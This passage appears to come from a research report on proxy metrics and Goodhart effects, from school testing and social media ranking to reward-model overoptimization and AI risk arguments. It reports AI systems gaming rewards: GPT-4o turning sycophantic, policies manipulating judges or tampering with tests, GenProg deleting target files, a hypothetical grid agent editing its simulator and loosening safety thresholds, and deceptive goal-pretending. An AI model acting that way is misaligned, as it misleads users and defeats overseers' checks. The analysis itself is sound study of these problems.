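Texas had one of the most celebrated state testing programmes of the 1990s. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on pupils' race or ethnicity. On NAEP, a national test, they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the rest of the country. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, well above the national gain, but still gained much more on its own test.

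The reading gap between white and black fourth-graders also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. On NAEP, it had grown slightly, to about one standard deviation in 1998, while on the state test it had shrunk substantially, to about half that size. Some of the difference between the tests could be an artefact, because a small share of pupils had already reached the top score on the state test.

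Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test usually did fairly well on the others, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.48. But the correlations between schools' average scores on the state mathematics test and on the other tests were between −0.07 and 0.03. School averages on the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88.

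The state test was therefore still a useful guide to individual pupils but almost useless for comparing these schools, though Texas used it partly for that purpose. A plausible explanation is that some schools prepared their pupils for the test much more intensively than others. The 20 schools came from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalize from them. With so few schools, these results could occur by chance even if the true correlation were about 0.4, but that would still be far below the correlations among the other tests.

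### What teachers did to raise scores

Koretz (2002) argues in *Limitations in the Use of Achievement Tests as Measures of Educators' Productivity* that simple test-based accountability can seriously inflate scores. Neal draws on Koretz to distinguish three ways teachers can do this. They can spend more time on tested topics and less on the rest of the subject, coach pupils in ways that raise scores without improving mastery, or cheat, for example by changing pupils' answers.

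Extra time on tested topics would explain why scores rise less on a broader test. Neal thinks it cannot easily explain cases where scores on the broader test stay flat or fall, and suspects coaching in those cases. In two Arizona school districts that introduced high-stakes tests, teachers assigned less writing and more exercises in finding mistakes in prepared passages. The change made sense as test preparation but probably made the pupils worse writers.

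*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that Kentucky teachers credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. This is useful evidence because the teachers had no obvious reason to play down their own success.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence that high stakes cause score inflation is thin, and that some researchers have wrongly dismissed cheating by educators as an explanation. The evidence from Kentucky and Maine partly supports this objection. But cheating to raise a score is also a response to the metric, so the dispute is mostly about whether raising the stakes increases the distortion or whether lax security is enough to cause it.

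Results from other places are mixed. Chicago introduced a high-stakes system in 1996. According to Neal, Jacob (2005) found that third- and sixth-graders then scored higher than the city's earlier trends predicted on the high-stakes test but not on a low-stakes one, while eighth-graders improved sharply on both. North Carolina paid teachers up to $1,500 if their school met its target. Mathematics results improved on both the state test and NAEP, but the share of eighth-graders proficient in reading on NAEP was lower for most of the following decade than in the late 1990s.

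### Experiments in Kenya and India

Comparisons between states cannot fully separate the effect of incentives from everything else that changed. Two randomized experiments can, and they reached different conclusions.

In Kenya, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 schools, 50 of which took part in a programme that offered teachers prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, based on the whole school's results in government exams. Pupils also took a second set of exams that had no effect on the prizes. Scores changed little in the first year. In the second year, scores on the government exams rose by 0.14 standard deviations relative to the other schools, but scores on the second set did not improve. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but their attendance and classroom teaching did not change. The gain on the government exams disappeared after the prizes ended.

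In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and Sundararaman studied a teacher bonus of 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average scores improved beyond the first five. The bonus depended on each teacher's own results in 100 schools and on the whole school's results in another 100. After two years, pupils in these schools were 0.28 standard deviations ahead of the control group in mathematics and 0.17 ahead in language. They also did better in subjects that earned no bonus.

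That last result is the strongest evidence against distortion in these studies. If teachers had taken time from other subjects to raise the rewarded scores, scores in the other subjects should have fallen. Perhaps better reading and arithmetic helped pupils in those subjects, or teachers simply worked harder. Neal's example of a teacher with 10 good hours to lose may not fit schools where teachers are often absent. But absence was a serious problem in Kenya too, so low initial effort does not explain why the results differed.

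Both experiments compare bonuses with no bonuses, and the Indian one also compares individual with group bonuses. Neither varies the size of the reward for a given result, so neither can show how true value changes across a range of incentive strengths.

A larger reward also may not make people try harder to improve the metric. In Nashville, teachers who volunteered for an experiment could earn $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000 by beating the 80th, 90th or 95th percentile of past performance. Fifth-graders made some gains in mathematics, but these did not last into the next school year, and pupils in the other grades showed no benefit. A New York programme paid the maximum bonus to 89% of eligible schools, but there was no clear evidence that pupils learned more. Neal points out that teachers may treat a very hard target as a lottery, while they can meet a very easy one with little extra effort.

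### Hospital waiting times

English hospitals faced a harsher incentive, because managers who missed waiting-time targets risked losing their jobs. From 2001 the government set maximum waits for planned treatment and shortened them in stages, to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had no comparable penalties, so it can serve as a rough control group. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, found that long waits fell in England relative to Scotland, but found no evidence that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left in worse health.

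England also required emergency departments to treat, admit or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reported gaming of the target, such as patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was ready to start the four-hour clock. But *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) found large improvements in waiting times and none of the harmful side effects it tested for.

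Both findings can be true, because some hospitals can cheat while most get faster. Patients also want short waits for their own sake, whereas a test score matters mainly as a sign of learning. In Baker's terms, the angle between the metric and the goal is probably smaller for waiting times than for test scores. The studies' conclusions still depend on which side effects the researchers could measure, and comparing two countries gives only two levels of pressure.

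### Whether the gap grows as people learn

Distortion could also grow over time while the reward stays the same, as people learn how to raise the score. The Kenyan gap appeared only in the second year, but that is only one year-to-year change. State tests provide a much longer record.

The most thorough analysis, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), compared state test trends with NAEP trends for 628 combinations of state, subject, grade and two-year period between 2009 and 2024. It excluded 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic, as well as cases where a state had changed its test. State scores rose by about 0.045 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. The difference was zero from 2011 to 2013 and between 0.04 and 0.09 in the other five periods.

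At that rate, the gap would reach a little under a quarter of a standard deviation after ten years, which is roughly steady growth. Earlier studies cited in *Two Watches* found larger differences, about 0.08 standard deviations every two years, in four states in the 1990s and in 26 states from 2003 to 2005. From 2015 on, state scores rose by 0.041 every two years while NAEP scores fell by 0.008. There was no comparison group of states without tests, so the small fall in NAEP scores cannot be attributed to the incentives.

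Results on the two tests can also differ without gaming. State tests follow the state's curriculum, so teachers may be getting better at teaching what the state asked them to teach. After allowing for sampling error, Reardon and colleagues estimate the correlation between state and NAEP trends at 0.47, or 0.61 since 2015. They estimate that it could be as high as 0.9 if the state scores contain other errors that they could not measure directly.

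Few of these gaps had long to grow, because states changed their tests or scoring in more than a third of cases between one NAEP year and the next. In theory, scores should inflate fastest in the early years of a new test, when teachers have most to learn about it. Kentucky's gap fits this prediction, since it grew by about 0.14 every two years after the test began, but it was measured differently. If the prediction is right, a gap should level off while the test stays the same and start growing again each time the test is replaced.

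Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that inflating scores requires this year's test to be partly predictable, for example in its content, format or style of question. Scores can be inflated even on a test that matches the curriculum perfectly, if people neglect other material that matters. Texas published its questions after each round and wrote new ones, but Klein and colleagues noted that the new questions closely resembled the old.

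Neal therefore recommends using separate tests to set pay and measure progress, and changing the questions and format of the pay test every year so that there is little to coach for. Scores from such a test would be hard to compare between years, but an employer could still pay teachers according to their rank within a year. *Pay by Design* describes a randomized trial in western China that compared three ways of ranking teachers by their pupils' scores. The most successful was based on a scheme by Barlevy and Neal that pays teachers according to how their pupils rank against comparable pupils. The trial is evidence that the design of an incentive matters, but it did not test whether changing the exam every year would stop the gap from growing.

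## Engagement ranking on online platforms

Social media companies also reward whatever raises a metric, in this case with an audience. They show people the posts and videos with the highest predicted engagement, such as clicks, views, replies and shares. Engagement is an easily measured proxy for what people get out of the service.

### How a platform ranks a feed

A platform has far more posts than it can show anyone, so it scores them separately for each user. Machine learning models predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

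score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

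The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each type of engagement. KVIA, an American television station, reported the weights in an internal Facebook note for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment 30. If a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of reacting with an emoji and a 0.5% chance of writing a significant comment, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40. A political argument with chances of 5%, 4% and 2% scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.85 and ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

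Companies tune the weights by experimenting on users. For the 2018 weights, Facebook analysed experiments that gave some people's posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response to such feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again, which is different from whether readers were glad to see the post.

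Optimization can get stronger when the models predict more accurately, the platform chooses from a larger pool of posts, or the company runs more experiments. It can also get stronger as the people who make the posts learn what scores well.

### Who chooses the goal

Engagement could be a proxy for several goals. A company might want users to be satisfied, to keep coming back, or to see what they would choose on reflection. Users mostly don't choose which of these goals a platform pursues. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams in January 2018 from helping users find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions".

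YouTube's help pages list two goals for its recommendations: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. But in a 2021 post, YouTube explained that it doesn't want to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though some people may be very satisfied by them. Demoting these videos lowers true value if the goal is what their fans enjoy, and raises it if the goal is for people to be well informed. The size of the gap between proxy and goal therefore depends on whose goal one measures.

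### YouTube: from views to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks. By 2011 the company had learned that people often clicked on a video and then left. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos with misleading titles and thumbnails and find only fans talking in their bedrooms, but each click still counted as a view.

In 2012 YouTube added watch time, the amount of time people spend watching, to its ranking. Views immediately fell by 20%, while YouTube reported at the time that total watching rose. This is good evidence that ranking for views had produced more views but less watching, though neither views nor watch time measures whether viewers were glad they watched.

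Creators tried to game the new metric too. Some made their videos shorter so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these changes could backfire, because the company was optimizing for how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube now asks a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five. Most people don't answer, so the company trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given, and tests it on survey answers kept out of the training data.

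Like a chatbot's reward model, the survey model may overrate the videos that a stronger search would select. YouTube keeps collecting new answers as its recommendations change, which should catch some of these errors, at least for the kind of viewers who answer surveys. The answers also reveal problems that watch time would miss. Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land that viewers complain of seeing the same recommendation too often, and that the company has tested hard limits on repeats.

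When YouTube demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with no limits, though the change might have been expected to reduce it. Presumably the videos attracted viewers in the moment but made them less keen to watch later. If so, part of the gap was between short-term and long-term watch time, and a company can find that kind of gap by running its experiments for longer.

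### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook went through a similar series of revisions. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the feed at first prioritized updates from friends, and in the early 2010s the company shifted it towards likes and clicks. Facebook intended the 2018 change to replace passive viewing with conversation between friends and family. Its 2021 internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, defends the change by citing research that linked meaningful engagement with friends and family to better wellbeing.

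Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site, and they did. That January, Huddleston (2018) reported in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* that changes to the feed had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. That is about two minutes for each of the 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook was willing to let one engagement metric fall to raise another, although its executives assured investors that advertising revenue would not suffer.

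The company later found flaws in the new metric. In documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, one staff member warned that counting each emoji reaction as five likes might favour controversial posts. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post focused on anger when all five new reactions got the extra weight. That makes the design look less cynical, but it still boosted posts that drew angry reactions.

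The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and eventually to zero, while "love" and "sad" ended at two. After the cut to zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. For this signal, at least, the extra weight had lowered quality without increasing activity.

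Another correction worked badly on posts with extremely high scores. When Facebook's software judged a post to be harmful, the company could halve its score, which moved most such posts well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top. This is a small example of extremal Goodhart, because the penalty worked for ordinary scores but failed for extreme ones.

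The public argument was mostly about the larger question of whether Facebook's ranking caused social divisions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a Facebook spokesman who denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, saying that some of them had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He is probably right that the feed was not the main cause, but his denial does not refute the narrower finding that a heavily weighted signal promoted posts that Facebook's own staff considered bad.

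Some later changes avoided the problem by showing people less civic and political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how Facebook showed civic content less often in feeds and stopped recommending civic and political groups. That may reduce harm, but it doesn't make engagement a better guide to which political posts are worth reading.

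### What Twitter users said they wanted

These histories rely heavily on company disclosures and leaks. Milli and colleagues collected independent evidence from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it. Their answers are a reasonable measure of true value if the goal is to serve users' considered judgement.

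The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the proxy rose. Overall, users said they valued the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in a chronological list, but they valued its political tweets less. Those political tweets also made readers feel worse about the opposing political side.

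Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each reader from the ten tweets the reader had rated most worth seeing. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that optimized stated preferences might therefore make people happier with their feeds but expose them to less disagreement. Whether that counts as a gap between proxy and goal depends, again, on the goal.

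The study is strong evidence that a gap existed, but it compares only two levels of optimization, with and without the algorithm, so it can't show whether a more accurate algorithm would have done better or worse. Even the chronological list reflects some optimization, because the algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what they write. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study covered only a single moment. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about the other party.

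### Advertising load

Advertising provides something closer to a full curve, because companies can vary how many ads people see. The proxy is revenue in a short experiment, and the company's goal is long-run revenue. The two differ because people who see too many poor ads learn to ignore them.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Showing people more ads changes their clicks immediately, and that effect hides the slower change in habits. To separate the two, they kept one group on the new version for months and each day showed it to a fresh second group drawn from people who normally saw the old version. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, so a difference in clicking had to come from what the first group had learned.

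*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports on ten changes to ad load and ranking. After each change, people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level and settled there, roughly along an exponential curve. The paper attributes the drift to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. The drift could go in either direction, and people clicked more after seeing better ads.

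Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. If that is right, the original ad load was past the turning point. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the click rate per ad is 1 when people are used to an ad load of 1, and that after the load changes, the rate eventually settles at 1.5 − 0.5 × load.

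| Ad load | Revenue in a short test | Click rate after learning | Revenue after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

In the short test, adding ads raises revenue at every step, but long-run revenue peaks at a load of 1.5. A company at a load of 2 could go back to 1 without losing long-run revenue, but a short test would show revenue falling by half, because users would still click at the low rate they had learned. Revenue would recover only as they began to trust the ads again.

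A straight-line response is plausible. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) reports an experiment that assigned each of almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an online radio service, to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listening time fell in a straight line as the number of ads per hour rose. The effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. If revenue is proportional to the number of ads people hear, a straight-line fall in listening means that revenue must peak and then decline as ads per hour increase.

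These are some of the best dose-response measurements for any online platform, and they support a rise followed by a fall. But the dose is the number of ads, which a manager can set without machine learning. The company also bears the long-run loss itself, so it has good reason to look for it.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots now have feedback buttons too, and developers can train on the ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

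OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of GPT‑4o's sycophancy to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

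OpenAI's checks before the release were also proxies. The standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluations and the user trial. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

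In this episode, a proxy failed in a widely used AI system after OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards. OpenAI does not report training harder on a fixed reward, so the episode cannot be placed on the rise-and-fall curves measured for reward models.

### Whether stronger ranking models caused the gaps

Platforms have often revised their metrics. These revisions show that the gaps between metrics and goals were real and that companies could find and narrow some of them. They are weaker evidence that the gaps grew as optimization got stronger. Clickbait was already a problem for YouTube in 2011, when its recommendations were much cruder than they are now, and Facebook reduced the harm from angry reactions by changing a weight, without making its predictions any less accurate.

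Better models could widen or narrow the gap between the proxy and the goal. A model that predicts angry comments more accurately will find more posts that provoke them, if the weights favour comments, while better predictions of survey answers will help find more videos that people are glad they watched. The metrics, the models and the users all changed together, so we cannot use the history to separate these effects.

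The published revisions are also a biased sample, because companies can only fix gaps they have noticed. Companies have sometimes accepted a visible loss when revising a metric, as YouTube did when its views fell by a fifth. But a gap that harms users or the public while helping the business over the long run would be slower to show up in a company's experiments, and the company would have less reason to fix it.

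A platform could test the claim directly by keeping the weights fixed, randomly assigning users to ranking models of different accuracy for several months, and asking them which posts they were glad to have seen. None of the studies or disclosures above includes that comparison.

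## Predicting far stronger optimizers from weak ones

No experiment can test a proxy against an optimizer that does not exist yet, so forecasts have to extrapolate from weaker ones. Gao and colleagues showed that this can work over a modest range. They chose the form of their best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment with 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The curve fitted to the smaller range predicted the new gold scores.

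Even with sixty times as many draws, the forecast reached about 30% beyond the data, because the law depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which rose from 2.4 to 3.2. The forecast also covered only the gold score. The curves for the proxy score came out too low when extended to high KL divergence, so a forecast of the gap would have been too small.

The pattern may hold more widely, since the constants changed smoothly with reward model size and Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves for WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser.

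The forecast, however, kept the same policy and only selected harder among its answers. Predicting what happens with a more capable policy is a different kind of extrapolation. Overoptimization was nearly the same for the two policy sizes tested. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may work like updating a prior, with the starting policy as that prior, so that a larger policy merely starts with a better model of how people write. If so, the result offers little guidance about a policy that can work out how its evaluator assigns scores.

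### Three curves with the same peak

Suppose true value peaks at a distance of 2 with a gain of 1. That makes a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n law, and a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 in the reinforcement learning law. The last column uses an invented curve with the same peak, (d/2) × e^(1 − d/2), whose gain shrinks toward zero after the peak but never becomes negative.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n law | Reinforcement learning law | Fading curve |
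|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 36 | −3.00 | −0.30 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100 | −15.00 | −3.05 | 0.09 |

Up to a distance of 3, the curves are at most 0.16 apart, a difference that noise between training runs could easily hide. At a distance of 6, one curve predicts a large loss, another a small loss, and the third still predicts a gain. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with real data, since the shapes of the best-of-n and reinforcement learning laws fitted their results about equally well.

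The best-of-n law can't be tested in practice at a distance of 6, because reaching 36 nats would take about 10^16 draws. Reinforcement learning can reach that distance, and Wolf and colleagues' small policies exceeded 200 nats.

Both laws eventually fail because true value has a minimum, which depends on what the system can affect. A chatbot that summarizes Reddit posts can at worst write terrible summaries, while an agent that runs a power grid can do far more damage. Even a perfect curve for the chatbot therefore could not be used to predict how far true value could fall for the agent.

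Gao and colleagues think the laws could break down suddenly once policies can manipulate the reward model, much as Pan and colleagues found that true value fell abruptly with larger networks.

Wang and colleagues similarly expect exploitation to escalate as policies become more capable. They describe four levels: exaggerating surface features such as length, faking the reasoning behind an answer, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests or tools. A curve measured while a policy is padding its answers may be little help in predicting what happens once a policy edits its tests. But the level also depends on what the optimizer is able to change. GenProg, a simple evolutionary search, deleted the files its output was supposed to match.

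### What a perfect optimizer would do

Marklund and colleagues analyse the extreme case of optimization instead of fitting curves. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. This excludes training a system to imitate human actions.

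In an energy-grid example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Anyone could patch this flaw after noticing it, but they argue that there are too many such flaws to list in advance.

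Their main theorem puts a number on this. It measures how many bits of information the objective carries about what the designer really wants. This is also the least information the designer must have supplied, for example in a set of choices between pairs of outcomes. For the average true value to reach a safety threshold T, the objective must carry at least

(1/p) × [ T × log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)) ] bits

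True value runs from −1 to 1. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one with the highest average. The quantity q is the average true value that results when a capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's, plus half a standard deviation. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities T and q.

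With T = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 − 0.49 = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. The table gives the total for different levels of attainability.

| Attainability p | Bits needed if q = 0.01 | Bits needed if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 9.0 million |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion | 9.0 billion |

The requirement depends mostly on how hard the outcomes are to attain. It grows a thousandfold when outcomes become a thousand times harder to attain, but less than fourfold when q becomes ten thousand times smaller.

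These amounts may be within reach. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, and probably many more, because predictable choices supply less. WorldPM used 15 million pairs, which is more than the minimum for an attainability of one in a million but about 155 times too few for one in a billion. Developers can also convey preferences through written text. However, the theorem gives only a minimum, so an objective with enough information could still be unsafe.

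A simple case shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose all possible outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the objective before finding out which one, and the agent will then pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. If a safe outcome is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the objective must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups to reach an average value of 0.5. This takes an average of at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits overall, most of which concern groups that turn out to be unattainable.

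### How much rests on the assumptions

Marklund and colleagues think the requirement would be much larger for a real coding agent than in the table. Describing one outcome in full, with every log and prompt, might take terabytes, and the plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

However, their formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which need not match how long they take to describe. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one, even if a full description would fill a terabyte. Identifying one takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that. They may be, since a long sequence of events can go wrong in many places, but the theorem does not prove it.

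The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. In the grid example, an agent that learned a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true value, and the agent knows in advance which outcomes share a cell. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining some outcome in a given cell.

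This could greatly reduce the requirement. If a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent can attain the cell about one time in a thousand, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. If a capable agent could almost always attain a cell, such as "the grid keeps running safely", the requirement would be only a few bits.

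Marklund and colleagues expect much less help from generalization because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, and grouping them saves nothing. The disagreement is therefore about how broad a category people can teach a system to recognize correctly. "The grid keeps running" is easy to teach and easy to attain, but it includes outcomes in which the agent has disabled the safety systems. Excluding those outcomes requires a category like "the grid keeps running safely," which is harder to teach.

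Two more of the theorem's assumptions probably make its requirement higher than current systems need. The theorem assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is attainable, and that the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences reveal. In practice, developers mostly collect comparisons of things their models actually did, so their labels cover attainable outcomes. This advantage would shrink with a much stronger agent, which could attain outcomes that no earlier model had produced.

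The agent in the theorem is also a perfect optimizer. The result describes the end of the curve but doesn't give the capability at which true value drops below the threshold. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and such a model may not be maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when these models are safe.

Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, covers the start of the curve, where optimization is weak. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some objective containing no more than that many bits will leave the designer better off than before deploying any AI, provided the agent optimizes it weakly enough. The theorem requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others.

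The proof shrinks the true reward by a factor η, adds random noise, and then applies exponential tilting to the starting policies. As the optimization strength λ rises from zero, true value at first increases at a rate equal to η times the variance of true value among those policies. For example, if η is 0.01 and the variance is 0.04, true value initially rises by 0.0004 per unit of λ.

This guarantees that a good objective exists, but not that a developer's objective will be good. The gain may also be tiny. If the conditions of both theorems hold, optimizing an objective with too little information can raise true value at first, but perfect optimization must leave true value below the safety threshold. The turning point could be within reach of today's training runs or far beyond any machine people will build.

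### Goals that are close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One is the assumption that a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. People's values differ somewhat, even after long reflection, so a range of goals is acceptable. An AI system's goal needs to fall within this range, and nobody knows how large it is. Grace expects errors to shrink as training data grows.

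Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component could ruin the future. Without a dislike of boredom, for instance, the best future might be the same perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also stops looking like a face, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. They learn faces better than a person could describe them, and might learn values in the same way.

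Whether a small error is safe depends on how it is spread across plans. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 0.1 on any plan, the plan with the highest score has a true value at most 0.2 below the best possible, because its own score is at most 0.1 too high and the best plan's score is at most 0.1 too low. This limit holds however strong the optimizer is, which is a good argument for Grace's view.

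More data usually reduces a proxy's average error, but the proxy can still be far off on the plan a strong optimizer would choose. A proxy that is exactly right about 999,999 plans in a million and overrates the remaining one by 100 has an average error of only 0.0001. A weak optimizer would almost never find that plan, while a strong one would choose it.

The face example is also about generating typical faces. Searching for the image with the highest score is a much more severe test of a model, as the unrecognizable "digits" and "starfish" found by the image searches showed. Grace also acknowledges that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, in which case its real goal could be almost anything.

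### Systems that do not seek extremes

Grace also doubts that useful systems will be strong maximizers. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees, but it doesn't look for other ways to reach that temperature, such as buying a mining company to pay for better heating. A house-tidying robot could run on a large set of rules, such as raising its hands when in the kitchen. It would reliably tidy the house but have no tendency to search for strange new ways to do so. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents".

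If strong maximizers do harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, their users will suffer smaller versions of that harm and should prefer something milder. She points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

This argument is strongest when the harm is quick, visible and falls on the user. Grace concedes that companies will probably use more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. Users may also want things that nobody knows how to do, such as curing a disease, and rules copied from human behaviour would not be enough for a system that has to find new methods. But finding a new method for one narrow task, as AlphaEvolve does, is very different from taking every opportunity to raise a score.

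For each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if the gap were real, which makes the arguments easier to check. In one description, demand goes mostly to systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. That fits the present poorly, because coding agents that work towards a goal over many steps have since become ordinary products. In another, AI systems make plans and pursue goals but rarely do anything shocking. That is closer to how current agents behave, though one agent in SpecBench replaced a working compiler with a lookup table.

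### Objectives that change

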